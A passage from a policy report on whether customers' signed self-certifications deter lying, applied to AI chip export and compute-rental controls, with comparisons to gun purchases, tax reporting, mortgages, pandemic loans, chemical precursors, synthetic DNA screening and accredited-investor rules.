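| Lui | Papers naming users in Malaysia and Singapore (alleged) | Manufacturers | Bank records, emails | At least 21 months | Charged, September 2026 |
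| Hsu and Hao Global | Shipping papers with false goods and recipients | Probably carriers and customs | Payments from China | A year at most | Pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Gong and Yuan | False customers; plans to mislead officials (alleged) | Sellers and US authorities | An undercover agent, workers' accounts | Unclear | Charged by December 2025 |
| Geng and Yang | A falsely labelled shipment (alleged) | Probably carriers and customs | Payments from the wrong companies, seized phones | Eight months | Charged, August 2025; one probably sentenced, June 2026 |
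| Florida group | False paperwork and contracts (alleged) | US authorities, and perhaps sellers | Payments from China | About a year from the first shipment | Charged, November 2025 |
| Aperia companies and executives | An Aperia company would be the end user (alleged) | Dell, Super Micro and Asus | Statements to the suppliers | 15 months to the first charges | Charged and contested |
| Megaspeed | None made public | Not known | Suspicious activity, sales records | No charge after about two years | Under criminal investigation |

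None of these accounts describes a lie detected from the form alone. In Zheng's case, the seller noticed who was missing from an email, and the chipmaker then looked for the end user. In several others, investigators had records of bank transfers that did not match the paperwork. A supplier could make the same comparison when payment arrives, at least if the customer pays from an account in China. Hsu's customers made this harder by routing payments through banks in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore.

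Public charges don't always show how an investigation began. Prosecutors describe the evidence they want a court to see and may leave out an informant or a tip from a competitor. Charges often cite phones and emails because investigators can seize them once they suspect someone.

The delays before charges are long for a buyer who needs chips for only a few months. English was charged 29 months after his first certificate, although in his case the chips never left. Lui's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, between 21 months and almost four years before the charges. Any servers that reached China had been running there for much of that time.

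### The sentence of a year and a day

On 12 June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China, according to Clough (2026). The court, the offence and the nationality match those in the ALX case, so the defendant was probably Geng or Yang.

The sentence of a year and a day is about 5% of the 20-year maximum for such a conspiracy. Federal prisoners can earn time off for good behaviour only if their sentence is longer than a year, so the extra day makes the defendant eligible. With the full reduction, the defendant would serve about ten months.

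A customer who estimated the penalty from the statute would therefore have greatly overestimated it in this case. That sentence may not be typical, since judges consider the value of the goods, the defendant's role and any help the defendant gave investigators. Hsu faced up to ten years for smuggling, and Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that he agreed to cooperate in the hope of a shorter sentence. The court scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but the outcome is unclear. Lui faces a maximum of 50 years on three counts, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*, though the ALX case suggests that an actual sentence can be far below the maximum.

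### Seventeen defendants and an unknown number of chips

The joint statement on Megaspeed also contains the official count. Business Today reports that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The six American cases in the table come to exactly 17 if Hao Global counts as a defendant, so they are probably the ones the departments meant. (Hsu, Gong and Yuan belong to a single investigation.)

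Estimates of the smuggling itself are much rougher. The PC Gamer article *Alleged three person smuggling operation accused of shifting tens of millions* repeats an allegation that smugglers sent $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened the controls. That would buy about 28,000 H100s at the price in Lui's order, assuming eight chips per server.

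The charged cases total roughly $1 billion, counting the $510 million that AP reports as diverted in the Super Micro case, Lui's $300 million, Hsu's $160 million and tens of millions in ALX shipments. The total rises to about $3 billion if all $2.5 billion in Super Micro orders went to China. On the lower total, six investigations covering about three years have accounted for roughly as much smuggling as the estimate attributes to one quarter.

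This comparison suggests that most smuggling goes unpunished, but it can't establish how much. The two figures may overlap, because Fox News reports that the $510 million in Super Micro servers left within a few weeks in 2025. The estimate is second-hand, and the value in the charged cases includes some attempted smuggling. If the $2 billion claim against Megaspeed is true, that company alone moved about twice the lower total for all six cases.

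The chance of detection depends on how many buyers lied, and even an accurate figure for smuggled chips would not give that number. If investigators caught six buyers, the chance was 20% if 30 had lied and 1% if 600 had. Six investigations are consistent with either, because an order placed with an undetected lie looks ordinary in the seller's files. The count is also consistent with penalties having deterred a thousand other buyers or none, since deterred buyers don't appear in court records.

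A smuggler's risk of being caught also grows with each false statement. ALX allegedly made at least 21 shipments before anyone was arrested. If each false shipment carried an independent 5% chance of detection, the chance of being caught at least once over 21 shipments would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. Prosecutions may therefore be a greater threat to a business that smuggles every month than to a company like Larkfield Trading, the invented furniture importer, which needs to lie only once.

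American courts could also reach most of the defendants. At least 12 of the 16 individuals lived in the United States, and Zheng, who lived in Hong Kong, came before a court in California. None of the 17 defendants appears to be the final Chinese user of the chips. The cases offer some support for the idea that penalties can deter fronts and brokers, who have reason to fear arrest, but almost none for the idea that penalties deter the customers who pay those fronts and brokers.

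The departments also say that Commerce's monetary penalties are 18 times higher than under the Biden administration. That figure covers all export-control cases, so it is weak evidence about chip buyers. A few very large settlements could explain the increase even if false statements are detected no more often than before.

### Lies told to rent chips or use a model

All of these cases concern purchased hardware, and in the American cases the charges depend on moving it abroad or planning to. In none of them is a customer charged merely for lying to rent computing power or to use an AI model. Megaspeed comes closest to an exception because it is a cloud company, but the government has not said whether it is investigating the company's cloud customers or only the movement of chips.

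Until November 2026 a Chinese company could often rent restricted chips abroad without breaking American law. The remote-access rule gives such companies more reason to lie and prosecutors more to charge. If cases under the rule take as long as those in the table, where charges came between three months and nearly four years after the false statement, a false answer given to a data centre in December 2026 could lead to charges at any time between March 2027 and late 2030.

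## Self-certification in gun sales, taxes and loans

The chip cases are too few to show how often customers lie or what keeps the others honest. Americans sign similar statements, also under threat of prison, when they buy guns, file tax returns or borrow money, and auditors and researchers have counted some of the lies. People lied least where somebody else held a record that would expose them, and heavy penalties without such a record deterred much less lying.

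### Buying a gun

Anyone who buys a gun from a licensed American dealer fills in Form 4473, which the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) publishes. The buyer states, among other things, whether he has a felony conviction, uses illegal drugs or is the actual buyer of the gun. A knowingly false answer that bears on whether the sale is lawful carries up to ten years in prison.

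To check the buyer's answers, the dealer sends the buyer's details to the FBI, or in some states to a state agency, which searches criminal and other records for anything that bars the purchase. Better records make this check stronger without any change in the penalty. *Gun Control* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, says that one of the databases the FBI uses for these checks more than doubled in size between 2010 and 2019. However, a dealer may hand over the gun if the FBI hasn't finished within three business days. If the FBI finds a barring record after that, it refers the case to ATF, according to the Office of Justice Programs.

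A denied gun buyer has usually just signed a false statement, with his name and address on it, in front of a witness, but prosecutors hardly ever charge him. GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2018) reports that the FBI's checks led to about 112,000 denials in the 2017 fiscal year, and that ATF referred about 12,700 of them to its field divisions for investigation. By June 2018, federal prosecutors had brought 12 cases, about one for every 1,060 referrals. The pattern was similar for denials in 2007, from which ATF's field offices referred 196 charges to prosecutors, most commonly for false information.

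Some denied buyers are innocent. The FBI's records contain mistakes, and a buyer with an old conviction may not realise that it bars him, in which case he didn't knowingly lie. Prosecutors also told GAO that these cases take a lot of work and do little for public safety compared with cases of gun violence. A denied buyer has left without a gun. Some ATF divisions send a warning notice instead, which costs almost nothing, but GAO found that the practice varied between divisions.

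So the record stops the sale, and the penalty seems to add little for people whose names are in the database. It is harder to say whether the check also deters people from trying. In a 2016 survey of American prisoners by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, only about 7% of those who had carried a gun during their crime had bought it from a licensed dealer in their own name. Far more had got it on the street or from family and friends. The check presumably led some of them to get their guns elsewhere, though criminals also have other reasons to prefer a gun that can't be traced to them.

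### The straw purchaser

Someone who would fail the check can send a straw purchaser with a clean record, who answers every question on the form truthfully except the one about being the actual buyer. The FBI searches for records about the straw purchaser, and no database shows who the gun is really for. Larkfield Trading's director acts as the same kind of stand-in when she signs for the owner in Shenzhen.

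ATF found straw purchases in about 40% of its trafficking investigations from 2017 to 2021. Dealers could stop some of these sales but aren't always willing to. Susan Sorenson and Katherine Vittes (2003) telephoned 120 dealers in the largest US cities and asked about buying a handgun for a boyfriend or girlfriend who needed one. Just over half were willing to sell.

When investigators catch a straw purchaser, they usually find the evidence outside the form. Bruce Abramski, a former police officer in Virginia, bought a pistol for his uncle and ticked the box saying he was the actual buyer. His uncle had sent him a $400 cheque with the gun's model written on it. Federal agents learned of the arrangement because they suspected Abramski of robbing a bank and found his uncle's receipt during a search. He was convicted and sentenced to probation. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), the Supreme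 Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, even though the uncle could lawfully have bought the gun himself.

Investigators are more likely to catch buyers who lie repeatedly. Dealers must report anyone who buys two or more handguns within a period of five business days, and police who recover a gun at a crime scene can identify its first buyer from the dealer's copy of Form 4473. Someone who lies once to buy one gun may never be reported or traced.

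In 2022 Congress created a specific offence of straw purchasing, with up to 15 years in prison, or 25 if the buyer knows that the gun is for certain serious crimes. By mid-2024 the Justice Department said it had charged more than 500 people under this offence and a related one for trafficking. That is a large increase from 12 cases, although the two figures cover different conduct. The increase doesn't show that fewer people now buy guns for others, and a longer sentence doesn't help identify the real buyer.

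### Income that somebody else reports

Taxes provide the clearest comparison, because the same taxpayer signs one return, under one threat of prosecution for perjury, for income of very different kinds. An American employer sends a statement of each worker's wages to the worker and to the IRS, and takes tax out of the wages before paying them. Banks send the IRS similar reports of interest but usually withhold nothing. Nobody reports most of what a self-employed plumber earns from households. The IRS estimated how much of each kind taxpayers misreport:

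| What the IRS receives | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| A report from the payer, with tax withheld | Wages | 1% |
| A report from the payer, nothing withheld | Interest and dividends | 6% |
| Little or nothing | Income from a one-person business | 55% |

Whether the IRS has a matching record can explain the difference, since the maximum sentence for a false return is the same in all three rows. A worker who leaves out his wages will probably get a letter from the IRS, because its computers compare his return with his employer's report. The plumber risks being caught only if an auditor checks his books, and even then the cash may not be recorded in them.

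The 55% figure overstates deliberate lying. Hemel, Holtzblatt and Rosenthal (2022), in *The Tax Gap's Many Shades of Gray*, warn against treating all unpaid tax as evasion, because in some cases the law is ambiguous and the IRS's view of the correct tax is debatable. Business income is also harder to calculate than a wage, so honest people make more mistakes with it. Even the best figures rest on old evidence. The IRS (2024) projected that Americans failed to pay on time $696 billion of the tax they owed for 2022, but it based this mainly on the behaviour it had found in audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts the annual loss from fraud at between $116 billion and $304 billion, which is about 2% to 6% of all tax owed, according to Reilly, in *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds*. The head of the IRS objected that even this definition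 of fraud was too broad.

But ambiguity and arithmetic are unlikely to explain a gap between 1% and 55%. A change in the American rules on children showed the effect of a record more directly. Until the mid-1980s, taxpayers could reduce their tax by listing dependent children, and nobody checked that the children existed. For 1987 the IRS began to require a Social Security number for each child over five, and about seven million dependents disappeared from tax returns. Some were real children without a number, and other changes in the tax rules removed a few more, but many had apparently never existed. The government didn't need to prosecute the people who had invented them. Sara LaLumia and James Sallee (2013) point out that far more taxpayers hadn't invented a child even when it was easy, so most people had been honest without the check.

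### The Danish experiment

Comparing wages with business income is an imperfect test because people who run their own businesses may differ from employees in how willing they are to cheat. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) addressed part of this problem through a field experiment with the Danish tax authority, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. In the first year, the authority thoroughly audited the returns of a random half and did not audit the other half.

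The audits showed that people evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others reported, and on roughly 40% of the income that only the taxpayer knew about. Because others report around 95% of income in Denmark, the country collects most of what it is owed despite heavy taxes. Danes seem to be unable, rather than unwilling, to cheat on most of their income.

The experiment also tested audits as a deterrent. The following year, people whom the authority had audited declared more self-reported income than people it had not. The authority then sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both groups before they finalised their returns. It told some that it would certainly audit them, and others that it would audit half of the people who received the letter. Both letters led people to declare more, and the threat of a certain audit had the larger effect. Neither the letters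 nor the earlier audits changed how much people declared of the income that others had already reported, because there was almost nothing to correct.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the chance of an audit matters where no record exists. It doesn't show whether the size of the penalty matters, because the penalty was the same for everyone. The audits must also have missed some income, especially cash, so the true rate of evasion on self-reported income was probably higher.

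### Letters that threaten an audit

An earlier American trial suggests that people with good advisers respond differently. In 1995, Minnesota's tax department wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to say it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian (2001) compared them with taxpayers who had received no letter. Low- and middle-income taxpayers who received the letter reported more tax than those who did not. The effect came mainly from people with business or farm income, who had more opportunity to cheat. But high-income taxpayers who received the letter reported sharply less tax.

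The researchers suspected that rich taxpayers and their advisers treat an audit as a negotiation. If the auditor will argue for a higher figure and won't find everything, it makes sense to start low. The result was surprising and came from a fairly small group, so it shouldn't carry much weight alone. It is still a problem for anyone who plans to warn corporate customers of an audit, because those customers resemble the wealthy taxpayers more than the plumbers.

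Neither trial compared the chance of an audit with the size of the fine. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) sent letters to more than 20,000 firms in Uruguay with varying, truthful figures for both. Firms paid more tax after reading about audits, but their responses to the figures didn't match what a careful calculation of expected cost would predict. The researchers therefore compared audits to scarecrows, which deter birds only by frightening them.

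The threat of an audit may also deter American taxpayers more than the actual risk warrants. The IRS audits about 0.4% of individual returns. Someone who hides $1,000 of tax and is caught in an audit pays $1,750, including a 75% civil fraud penalty, so the expected cost at that audit rate is $7. Taxpayers still report nearly half of the income that the IRS has little means of checking, although on those figures declaring cash income makes no financial sense. Many of them must either dislike lying or think an audit is much more likely than it is.

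Staff cuts at the IRS are now testing how long such beliefs last. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the agency's auditing and collections staff fell by almost 10,000 between the 2024 fiscal year and January 2026, and that audits brought in 35% less money in the 2025 fiscal year than the year before. Tax lawyers quoted in Hindustan Times' *America's New Tax Mantra* say that more clients seem eager to cheat. If the Danish results apply, wage earners will go on reporting accurately, but people whose income nobody else reports to the IRS will declare less of it. Nobody can check this yet, because the IRS has delayed the update of its tax gap estimates that was due in autumn 2025, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion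 Estimate as Latest* reports that the estimate for 2022 was still the latest on 17 November 2026.

### Who will live in the house

American mortgage lenders charge less, and often accept a smaller down payment, if the borrower will live in the property, because people try harder to keep their own home than an investment. Borrowers have to state whether they will live there. A standard mortgage contract for a primary home requires the borrower to move in within 60 days and stay for at least a year. Knowingly lying to influence a federally insured lender carries up to 30 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

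This is a statement about future conduct, like Larkfield's about its retail model, and a lender can't verify it on the day of signing, though researchers can later. In *Owner-Occupancy Fraud and Mortgage Performance* (2023), Ronel Elul, Aaron Payne and Sebastian Tilson of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia matched mortgage records with the borrowers' credit files, which list a current address. They counted a buyer as fraudulent if he had promised to live in the property, hadn't moved to its area within a year, and had another mortgage.

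They found more than 22,000 such borrowers among about 584,000 loans from 2005 to 2017, or nearly 4%. That figure understates how often people lie when they have a reason to, because most buyers do intend to live in their new home. Among those who behaved like investors, about a third had claimed to be owner-occupiers. A cloud provider could misjudge its own forms in the same way, because if 99 of every 100 customers are honest, those 99 may simply have had nothing to hide.

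The method will have flagged some borrowers who intended to move in but then lost a job or a spouse, and it would have missed liars who already lived near the property. But the flagged borrowers defaulted at a rate 75% higher than similar borrowers who admitted to being investors, which would be odd if most had merely changed their plans.

Prosecutors seldom act on such lies. Federal courts sentenced only 38 people for mortgage fraud of any kind in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the US Sentencing Commission. About one investor in three signed a false statement despite a maximum sentence of 30 years. It is unclear why the rest told the truth. Some may have feared prosecution, but others may have disliked lying or expected the lender to ask why they wanted a second home so close to the first. Lenders could have checked the borrower's address after a year, as the researchers did, but a lender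 that has sold the loan by then has little reason to check.

### Pandemic loans

The Paycheck Protection Program relied on applicants' signed statements and paid at once. Between April 2020 and May 2021, private lenders made more than 11 million loans worth about $800 billion to help small businesses keep their staff through the pandemic. The government guaranteed every loan in full and forgave it if the business spent the money mainly on wages. An applicant certified that the business had been operating in February 2020, that it needed the money and that its payroll figures were true. The form listed the penalties for lying, including up to 30 years in prison, the same maximum that mortgage applicants face.

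Congress wanted the money to arrive before businesses closed, so the rules let lenders rely on the borrower's certifications. Lenders earned a fee for each loan and lost nothing if the loan was fraudulent, as long as they had followed the rules.

John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Prateek Mahajan (2023) looked for suspicious loans in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* They used four main signs:

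- the business did not appear in state registers
- several businesses at one home address had received loans
- the reported pay per employee was implausibly high for the industry and area
- the number of employees did not match what the same business had told another relief programme

They flagged about 1.4 million loans worth $64 billion, or 8% of the money. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration, the agency that ran the programme, also estimated the potential fraud at $64 billion in 2023. The agency thought this far too high and put likely fraud at $36 billion across all its pandemic programmes. Some suspicious loans may be legitimate, because a real business can operate from a shared house and a small trader may never have needed to register.

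The researchers also found that suspicious loans were concentrated at certain online lenders, where the rate was about four times as high in 2021 as at the start. Every applicant at every lender signed the same certification under the same threat. Dishonest borrowers probably sought out the lenders that checked least, and word of how easy it was may have spread. Either explanation suggests that the lender's willingness to check mattered more than the certification's wording.

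By May 2023, the inspector general's work on the Paycheck Protection Program and a second pandemic loan scheme had led to 1,011 indictments. Even if all of them had concerned the first programme, that would be one for about every 1,400 loans the researchers flagged. More charges have followed, and prosecutors have ten years to bring them because Congress extended the deadline in 2022. The extra time helps to recover money, but it could not have deterred anyone who borrowed in 2020.

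The threat of an audit may have worked on listed companies. In late April 2020, the Treasury warned that those with other sources of money would find it hard to certify that they needed a loan, and promised to review every loan above $2 million. Dozens of listed companies returned the money. Newspapers were also criticising them by name at the time, so the threat of an audit was not the only pressure on them. Both pressures depended on the companies being large and easy to find, so neither would have worried someone who had invented a farm with ten employees.

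### A customer abroad

Gun sales offer the most encouraging lesson for suppliers of chips and computing power. A buyer who fails the background check doesn't get the gun, whether or not anyone prosecutes him, so refusing a sale based on records works just as well on a customer in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen as on one in Texas. BIS's lists of restricted companies work this way. They stop a company that gives its real name, but a straw purchaser can evade them as easily as the FBI's check.

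Third-party tax reporting is harder to reproduce for cloud compute. An employer's report is convincing because the employer has no interest in helping a worker hide wages and would have to alter its own accounts to do it. If Larkfield names a Malaysian retailer as the client for its model, the retailer's confirmation helps only if the retailer is independent, because the owner in Shenzhen can pay a friend to send one. No third party has to report what a customer did with rented chips, so a statement of purpose is as hard to verify as the plumber's cash income.

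The 55% figure can't be applied directly to cloud customers, because nearly every taxpayer gains by hiding income, while most people who rent chips have an ordinary use for them and no reason to disguise it. The third of property investors who lied about living in the house is a closer comparison, since it counts only people with something to gain. But those investors had American addresses, credit histories and houses that a lender could seize, and the Danish taxpayers were within easy reach of the authority that wrote to them. A letter promising Larkfield an audit would have to worry a director with few assets and an owner whom no American court can summon. No experiment has tested letters on people in that position.

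A provider can compare what a customer has told different parties without needing a foreign court or a central register. Researchers caught some pandemic loan borrowers this way, because they had told one programme that they had ten employees and another that they had one. Larkfield's bank in Kuala Lumpur, its landlord and the Malaysian tax office presumably all believe that it imports furniture. Before connecting the first chip, a provider could ask for copies of Larkfield's bank, lease and tax papers and compare them with its story about a language model for retailers.

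## Self-certification in chemicals, synthetic DNA, securities and age checks

Gun dealers and tax offices can often rely on facts that someone else has recorded, but a cloud provider often has to judge a customer's intentions, which no record shows, or a status that anyone can claim with a click. Sellers of hazardous chemicals, synthetic DNA, private investments and online pornography face the same problem. Regulators of chemicals, DNA and pornography have come to rely less on the buyer's word, while the American securities regulator has come to rely on it more. Since 2025, its staff have accepted a signed statement from investors who put in a large enough sum.

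### Explosives precursors

An explosives precursor is a chemical with ordinary uses that someone could also turn into an explosive. The EU bars the general public from buying the riskiest precursors above set concentrations, although a member state may license individuals to buy some of them. Farms and factories can still buy them for their work, so the seller has to decide whether a buyer is a genuine professional.

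*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* requires anyone selling a restricted chemical to a business to ask for proof of identity and for the business's trade, company number and intended use of the chemical. The seller must then assess whether that use fits the trade. A furniture importer that ordered a restricted chemical for treating crops would fail this test, and Larkfield Trading would fail it too if a cloud company applied it.

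Member states may use the European Union's standard form, *Customer's Statement* (2019). In the Northern Ireland version of the same name, the buyer declares that the product is "only for the indicated use, which is in any case legitimate" and promises to resell it only to customers who make a similar declaration. These promises pass down the supply chain with the chemical, whereas statements about AI chips go in the opposite direction, from the tenant to the exporter.

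The seller can check the buyer's identity and company number, but can check the stated use only by comparing it with the buyer's trade. The regulation requires the seller to "request" proof of identity. Fecc's *Regulation 2019/1148 Additional Guidance on Article 8* (2024), written for chemical distributors, argues that the seller must also verify it. A seller that has checked a customer need not check again for a year unless an order differs significantly from earlier ones.

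The seller must also report any suspicious order to the authorities within 24 hours, even if it refuses the sale. Warning signs include a buyer who can't explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or insists on paying in cash. This duty is stricter than BIS's guidance on red flags, under which a chip supplier can decline an order it doubts without reporting it. If a cloud company turned Larkfield away, it could try another provider the next day, and the second provider would probably not know about the refusal.

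A buyer can pass a check that compares their trade with the product's intended use by inventing a suitable trade. Before Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, he registered a farming company and bought fertiliser through it, which was a plausible order for a farm. Customs officers had also given his name to Norway's security service because of a small chemical purchase abroad, but the service didn't follow this up in time. The official inquiry concluded in 2012 that the service could have become aware of him before the attacks with better working methods, although it did not find that the service could have prevented them.

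The European Union acknowledges in the preamble to its 2019 regulation that earlier controls had not adequately prevented criminals from getting explosives precursors. The regulation requires sellers to keep customers' details for 18 months, because someone may build a bomb long after buying the ingredients. Member states set the penalties. There appears to be no public estimate of how many buyers lie on the form, so the regulation's record can't show whether those penalties deter anyone.

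### Cold medicine and the purchase log

The American evidence is better and comes mostly from sales of cold medicine. Illegal drug makers can turn pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant, into methamphetamine. Since 2006, federal law has required most buyers to show photo identification and sign a logbook. The logbook must carry a warning that a false entry can be a crime under section 1001, the general law against lying to the government. The law also limits each buyer to 9 grams in 30 days.

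A sales log prevents repeat purchases only if somebody compares the entries. The pharmacy chain CVS introduced an electronic log that recorded each sale but didn't stop the same person from buying several times in one day. People buying for illegal drug makers noticed, and in 2010 CVS agreed to pay $77.6 million to settle the government's case over the sales. Prosecutors could pursue CVS much more easily than thousands of shoppers who each bought a few boxes.

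Many states later connected shops to a shared database that blocks sales over the limit. GAO, the federal auditor, found in its 2013 report *State Approaches Taken to Control Access to Key Methamphetamine Ingredient* that these systems helped enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of drug laboratories that police found. Organisers paid groups of people to buy small amounts each, and some used false identification. The number of laboratories fell in Oregon and Mississippi, which required a doctor's prescription, although in Oregon it had been falling before the requirement began.

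In a study of state limits on pseudoephedrine sales, Carlos Dobkin, Nancy Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg (2014) estimated that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but they found no clear fall in use of the drug or in drug arrests. Large producers in Mexico, who didn't buy their ingredients at American pharmacies, could supply the market in place of the small producers the laws had stopped.

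Action against large suppliers had a bigger effect, at least for a time. In 1995 the US government shut down two companies that it believed supplied more than half of the country's methamphetamine precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions halved. The price returned to its old level within four months, and most of the other effects had largely disappeared within 18 months.

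A shared log would address a gap in the rules for compute. BIS's limit for Chinese-owned customers, about 758 H100s, applies to each data centre separately. A Shenzhen company could rent 400 H100s from each of five unrelated data centres, 2,000 in all, without putting any of them over the limit, provided that none had other Chinese-owned customers and BIS didn't treat the sites as linked. No provider would see the total. But the pseudoephedrine log counts purchases under the name on an identity card, and a compute log that relied on customers' names in the same way would list five shell companies as five small customers. It would have to identify their real owner.

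### Synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA made to a sequence they specify. The manufacturers screen the customer and check whether the sequence comes from a dangerous organism. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces these checks to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, and describes how American practice has developed since then through a series of reactive steps by government and private groups.

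Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) recommends that suppliers of synthetic DNA verify every customer's identity and, if an order contains a "sequence of concern", also verify that the order is legitimate. The White House's 2024 framework adopted the same approach for suppliers to federally funded laboratories. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025), the identity check covers the customer's contact name, institution, address and contact details.

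This division of work is sensible because the supplier asks its hardest questions only about the few orders where a lie could be dangerous. It depends on the supplier being able to examine the product before shipping it.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested how well DNA suppliers screened orders in practice. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, he explains that his laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, including from companies that check orders for hazards. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped the pieces. The 36 included 12 of the 13 suppliers that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen orders. One company noticed the hazard and asked for proof of biosafety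 approval.

The test shows that a rule to question suspicious customers achieves little if the supplier doesn't notice which orders are suspicious. It doesn't show that customers lie under close questioning, because hardly any supplier got that far. Esvelt does not blame the suppliers alone. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* describes a similar later case, in which the think tank received a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome at its shared office, with no questions asked.

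On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes. The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. An approved supplier must:

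- verify its customers
- have a screener check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

Until now, suppliers have largely attested to their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screeners, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. NIST will also run mock attacks on screeners and suppliers, much as Esvelt did. Invented applicants could be used in the same way to test how well cloud companies check their customers.

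The penalty suits federally funded laboratories. A laboratory that breaks the rules can immediately lose its federal funding and be barred from more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university. The government can stop paying a grant without extraditing anyone or winning a criminal trial. But the policy doesn't cover private companies or individuals without federal grants, and the threat of losing funding wouldn't deter them.

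NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and it wants Congress to extend the duty to every supplier. Companies that make synthetic DNA have also asked for a law. Their leaders signed an open letter in June 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A careful supplier gains from such a law because it no longer loses customers to a careless one. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell in the United States. American rules could influence foreign cloud companies in the same way if they need American chips.

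### Investors who say they are wealthy

Companies that sell shares to the American public must normally publish detailed information about themselves. They can avoid this by selling privately to "accredited investors", who are presumed able to protect their own interests. An individual usually qualifies by earning more than $200,000 a year, or $300,000 with a spouse or partner, or by having a net worth of more than $1 million, excluding their home.

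Two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) exemptions differ in how far a company can rely on an investor's own statement that they are accredited. Under Rule 506(b), the company may not advertise the offering and needs only a reasonable belief that an investor is accredited, usually based on a questionnaire the investor fills in. Under Rule 506(c), in force since 2013, the company may advertise to anyone but must take reasonable steps to verify that each buyer is accredited. It can check tax forms or bank statements, or get a letter from the investor's lawyer or accountant.

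Companies overwhelmingly choose not to verify. In the year to June 2023, they raised about $2.7 trillion under Rule 506(b) and $169 billion under Rule 506(c), which allows advertising but requires verification, according to the SEC's small-business office. This is partly because many investment funds already know their investors and don't need to advertise. But investors also dislike handing over tax returns, and a company that demands them may lose the sale to one that doesn't.

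In March 2025 the SEC's staff made verification easier by agreeing that a company may treat a high minimum investment as sufficient evidence that an investor is accredited. The minimum is generally at least $200,000 for an individual or $1 million for a legal entity. The investor must also state in writing that they are accredited and that nobody else is financing the minimum investment specifically so that they can invest, and the company must have no actual knowledge to the contrary.

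The payment works as evidence because most people who aren't wealthy don't have $200,000 to invest, even if they are willing to sign a false statement. This doesn't work for compute, because a large prepayment shows that a customer has money, and the company behind Larkfield has plenty. It doesn't show who owns the customer or what the customer wants the chips for.

There is little good evidence on how many investors lie. Fewer now need to, because the SEC has kept the income and wealth limits close to their 1982 levels while prices and incomes have risen. The share of households that qualify grew from about 2% in 1983 to more than 18% in 2022, according to an SEC staff review. Investors who lie usually put their own savings most at risk, by giving up protections meant for them, so prosecutors have little reason to pursue them. The company faces more legal risk, because investors may be able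 to demand their money back if it loses the exemption.

Britain relies even more heavily on signed statements. A firm may promote shares in unlisted companies, without the usual safeguards, to people who sign a statement that they are wealthy or experienced. To qualify as wealthy, a person needs an income of at least £100,000 or assets of at least £250,000, not counting a home or pension. The firm needs reasonable grounds to believe that the person has signed the statement, but it generally doesn't have to verify that the statement is true.

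When the Treasury consulted on these exemptions in 2021, it was concerned that some sellers were coaching ordinary savers to sign. In such cases the seller wants the false answer and helps the customer give it, so warning the customer about penalties would miss the person who arranged the lie. A cloud salesperson on commission could do the same by telling Larkfield's director which answer about headquarters will get the account approved.

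In January 2024 the Treasury raised the limits to £170,000 of income or £430,000 of assets. It also rewrote the statements so that investors must give details, such as approximate income, instead of only ticking a box. Start-up investors protested that the higher limits would shut out many of them, especially women and people outside London, and the Treasury restored the old limits eight weeks later. It kept the requirement for details, which makes it harder to sign without thinking and gives an investigator a specific figure to check. Suppliers of compute could similarly ask a customer to name its parent company and largest shareholders instead of asking it to confirm that it has no Chinese parent.

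### Declared ages

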